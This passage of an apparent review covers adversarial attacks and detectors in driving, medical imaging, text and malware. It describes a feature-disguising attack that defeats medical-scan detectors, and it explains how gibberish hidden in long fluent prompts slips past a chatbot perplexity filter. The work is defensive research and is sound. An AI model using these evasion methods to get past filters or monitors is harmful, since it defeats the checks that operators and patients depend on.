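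To measure how much harm a defence prevents, researchers need to run the same scenarios with and without it. *SafeCoop* (2025) does this in 32 simulated scenarios, comparing collisions and completed routes with no attack, with an attack, and with an attack and a defence. However, its defence consists of language-model agents rather than an OOD filter. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) connects the alarms of a collision-predicting monitor to the brakes of a simulated car, but it tests the monitor in dangerous traffic without an attacker.

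### Medical images

Plain attacks on medical scans are more damaging and easier to detect than attacks on photographs. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked networks that diagnose eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. With perturbations limited to 1/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of all three to below 1%.

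Kernel density estimation, which had failed against plain attacks on CIFAR-10 in 2017, had an AUROC of at least 99.29 against FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W on all three kinds of scan. By the bound used earlier for the Mahalanobis detector, it therefore flags at least 86% of attacked scans at a 5% false positive rate. Local intrinsic dimensionality was less reliable, with an AUROC of only 65 for FGSM on skin images.

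Ma and colleagues trained these detectors on attacked scans, which an operator may not have. They also report that a detector trained on FGSM or PGD reached an AUROC of 100 against the other attacks. But they used the same underlying scans for training and testing, so the result probably overstates how well the detector would handle new attacks on new patients' scans.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, explain why plain attacks stand out. Many medical networks choose between two labels, such as "healthy" and "diseased". If the attacker wants label 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's features is

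$$\nabla_h J = (1 - p_1)(w_0 - w_1)$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the weights for the two labels. The probability $p_1$ changes during the attack, but it affects only the length of this gradient. Every step therefore tries to push the features in the same direction, and they end up far from those of any normal scan. With more than two labels, the direction can change from step to step.

Medical features are also easy to move. In a test with a budget of 1/256, Yao and colleagues raised the average output of a late layer by 1.67 for eye scans and by only 0.07 for CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker can use this sensitivity to hide the attack as well. Their disguised attack adds a penalty at each layer $l$ of the network:

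$$J_{\mathrm{hide}} = \sum_l \frac{\lambda_l}{2} (h_l - \mu_l)^\top \Sigma_l^{-1} (h_l - \mu_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the list of features at that layer, $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ describe a group of clean scans with the label the attacker wants, and $\lambda_l$ is a weight. A low penalty means that the attacked scan resembles those clean scans throughout the network. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors under BIM, without and with the disguise:

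| Detector | Eye scans, plain | Eye scans, disguised | Chest X-rays, plain | Chest X-rays, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.0 | 74.2 | 100 | 73.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6 | 6.4 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.8 | 78.3 | 100 | 48.6 |
| Support vector machine | 99.5 | 28.6 | 100 | 16.7 |
| Neural network | 100 | 60.0 | 100 | 31.8 |

The attack weakens the Mahalanobis detector most, as one would expect, because the penalty is itself a Mahalanobis distance. With an AUROC of 6.4%, the detector can flag at most 6.7% of attacked eye scans at a 5% false positive rate. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the scans, so at least 92.8% would be undetected errors.

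The disguise also lowered the scores of detectors it did not directly target. In contrast, an attack aimed at kernel density estimation on eye scans cut that detector's AUROC to 51.6 but left the Mahalanobis detector's at 86.5. Using several detectors might stop an attacker who targets only one, but it gives much less protection against an attack that makes the features look normal.

The attacker doesn't need the network's weights. When Yao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew only the network's design and allowed a budget of 4/256, the disguised attack succeeded on 68% of eye scans, compared with 83% without the disguise. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 9.1 against the disguised attack. A follow-up, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), again found the disguise much better at manipulating features than earlier detector-aware attacks.

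*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a more recent detector, which adds weak random noise to a scan and flags the scan if the network's output changes too much. The noise hardly affects the output on a clean scan but disrupts an attacker's carefully chosen changes. The threshold is twice the standard deviation of the output changes on clean scans.

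Across chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, this method flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones, so on average at most 5.2% of attacked images could be misclassified without being flagged. The method did as well against DeepFool as against PGD, unlike the Mahalanobis detector on photographs. These results are for the noise level that worked best, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

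These results cover attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* also relied on random noise, and it failed once the attack accounted for that noise. An attacker might defeat the medical detector in the same way, by searching for a change to the input that still works after the noise is added.

### Text and malware

An attacker can change text by swapping words for near-synonyms or adding a string of characters, but not by tiny amounts, as with pixel brightness. A density detector for text can work like the Mahalanobis detector, by comparing a sentence's features with those of normal sentences. A synonym may change the classifier's answer while leaving the sentence ordinary, so whether the detector flags the attack again depends on how far the features move.

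For chatbots, an operator can use a perplexity filter, which measures how surprising a prompt is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives each word of a fluent prompt a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. For gibberish with a probability of 0.0001 per word, it is 10,000. The filter can therefore catch attacks that add gibberish, but not a harmful request in fluent English, which has low perplexity. An attacker can also hide the gibberish in a longer text. Ten such words after 90 fluent ones give an overall perplexity of only 20, so the filter needs to check short stretches separately.

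In malware detection, the attacker has to keep the program working but can add harmless code. A drift detector, used mainly because malware changes over time, flags programs that differ from the training data. Unusual added code may trigger the detector, but code copied from common harmless programs may make the malware look more typical and help it past both the classifier and the detector. These points about text and malware follow from how the scores work, and measured detection rates could differ considerably between attacks.

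### Evidence from real use

The medical studies in this section used attacks on public collections of scans, and the driving studies used simulators. None involved a deployed filter facing real attackers. A simulator lets researchers repeat a crash safely, but they choose the attacks, the weather and how often an attack occurs. A simulator can't show which attacks real attackers would attempt, or how they would respond when a filter blocked them.

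*A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* recommends stating exactly what an attacker can reach, such as the sensor, the network connection or the detector itself. It also argues that a detector that fails against a fully informed attacker can still be useful in practice. That is reasonable, but showing that a detector is useful would require evidence about the attackers the system actually faces.

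False alarms are also hard to judge from short tests. Cai and Koutsoukos saw none in 108 ordinary runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7% per run (at 95% confidence). In a hospital, the rarity of attacks matters more. If one scan in 10,000 were attacked, the detector of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska would raise about 316 false alarms for every attack it caught. Radiologists might then start to ignore the alarms, and a test on stored scans can't measure whether they would.
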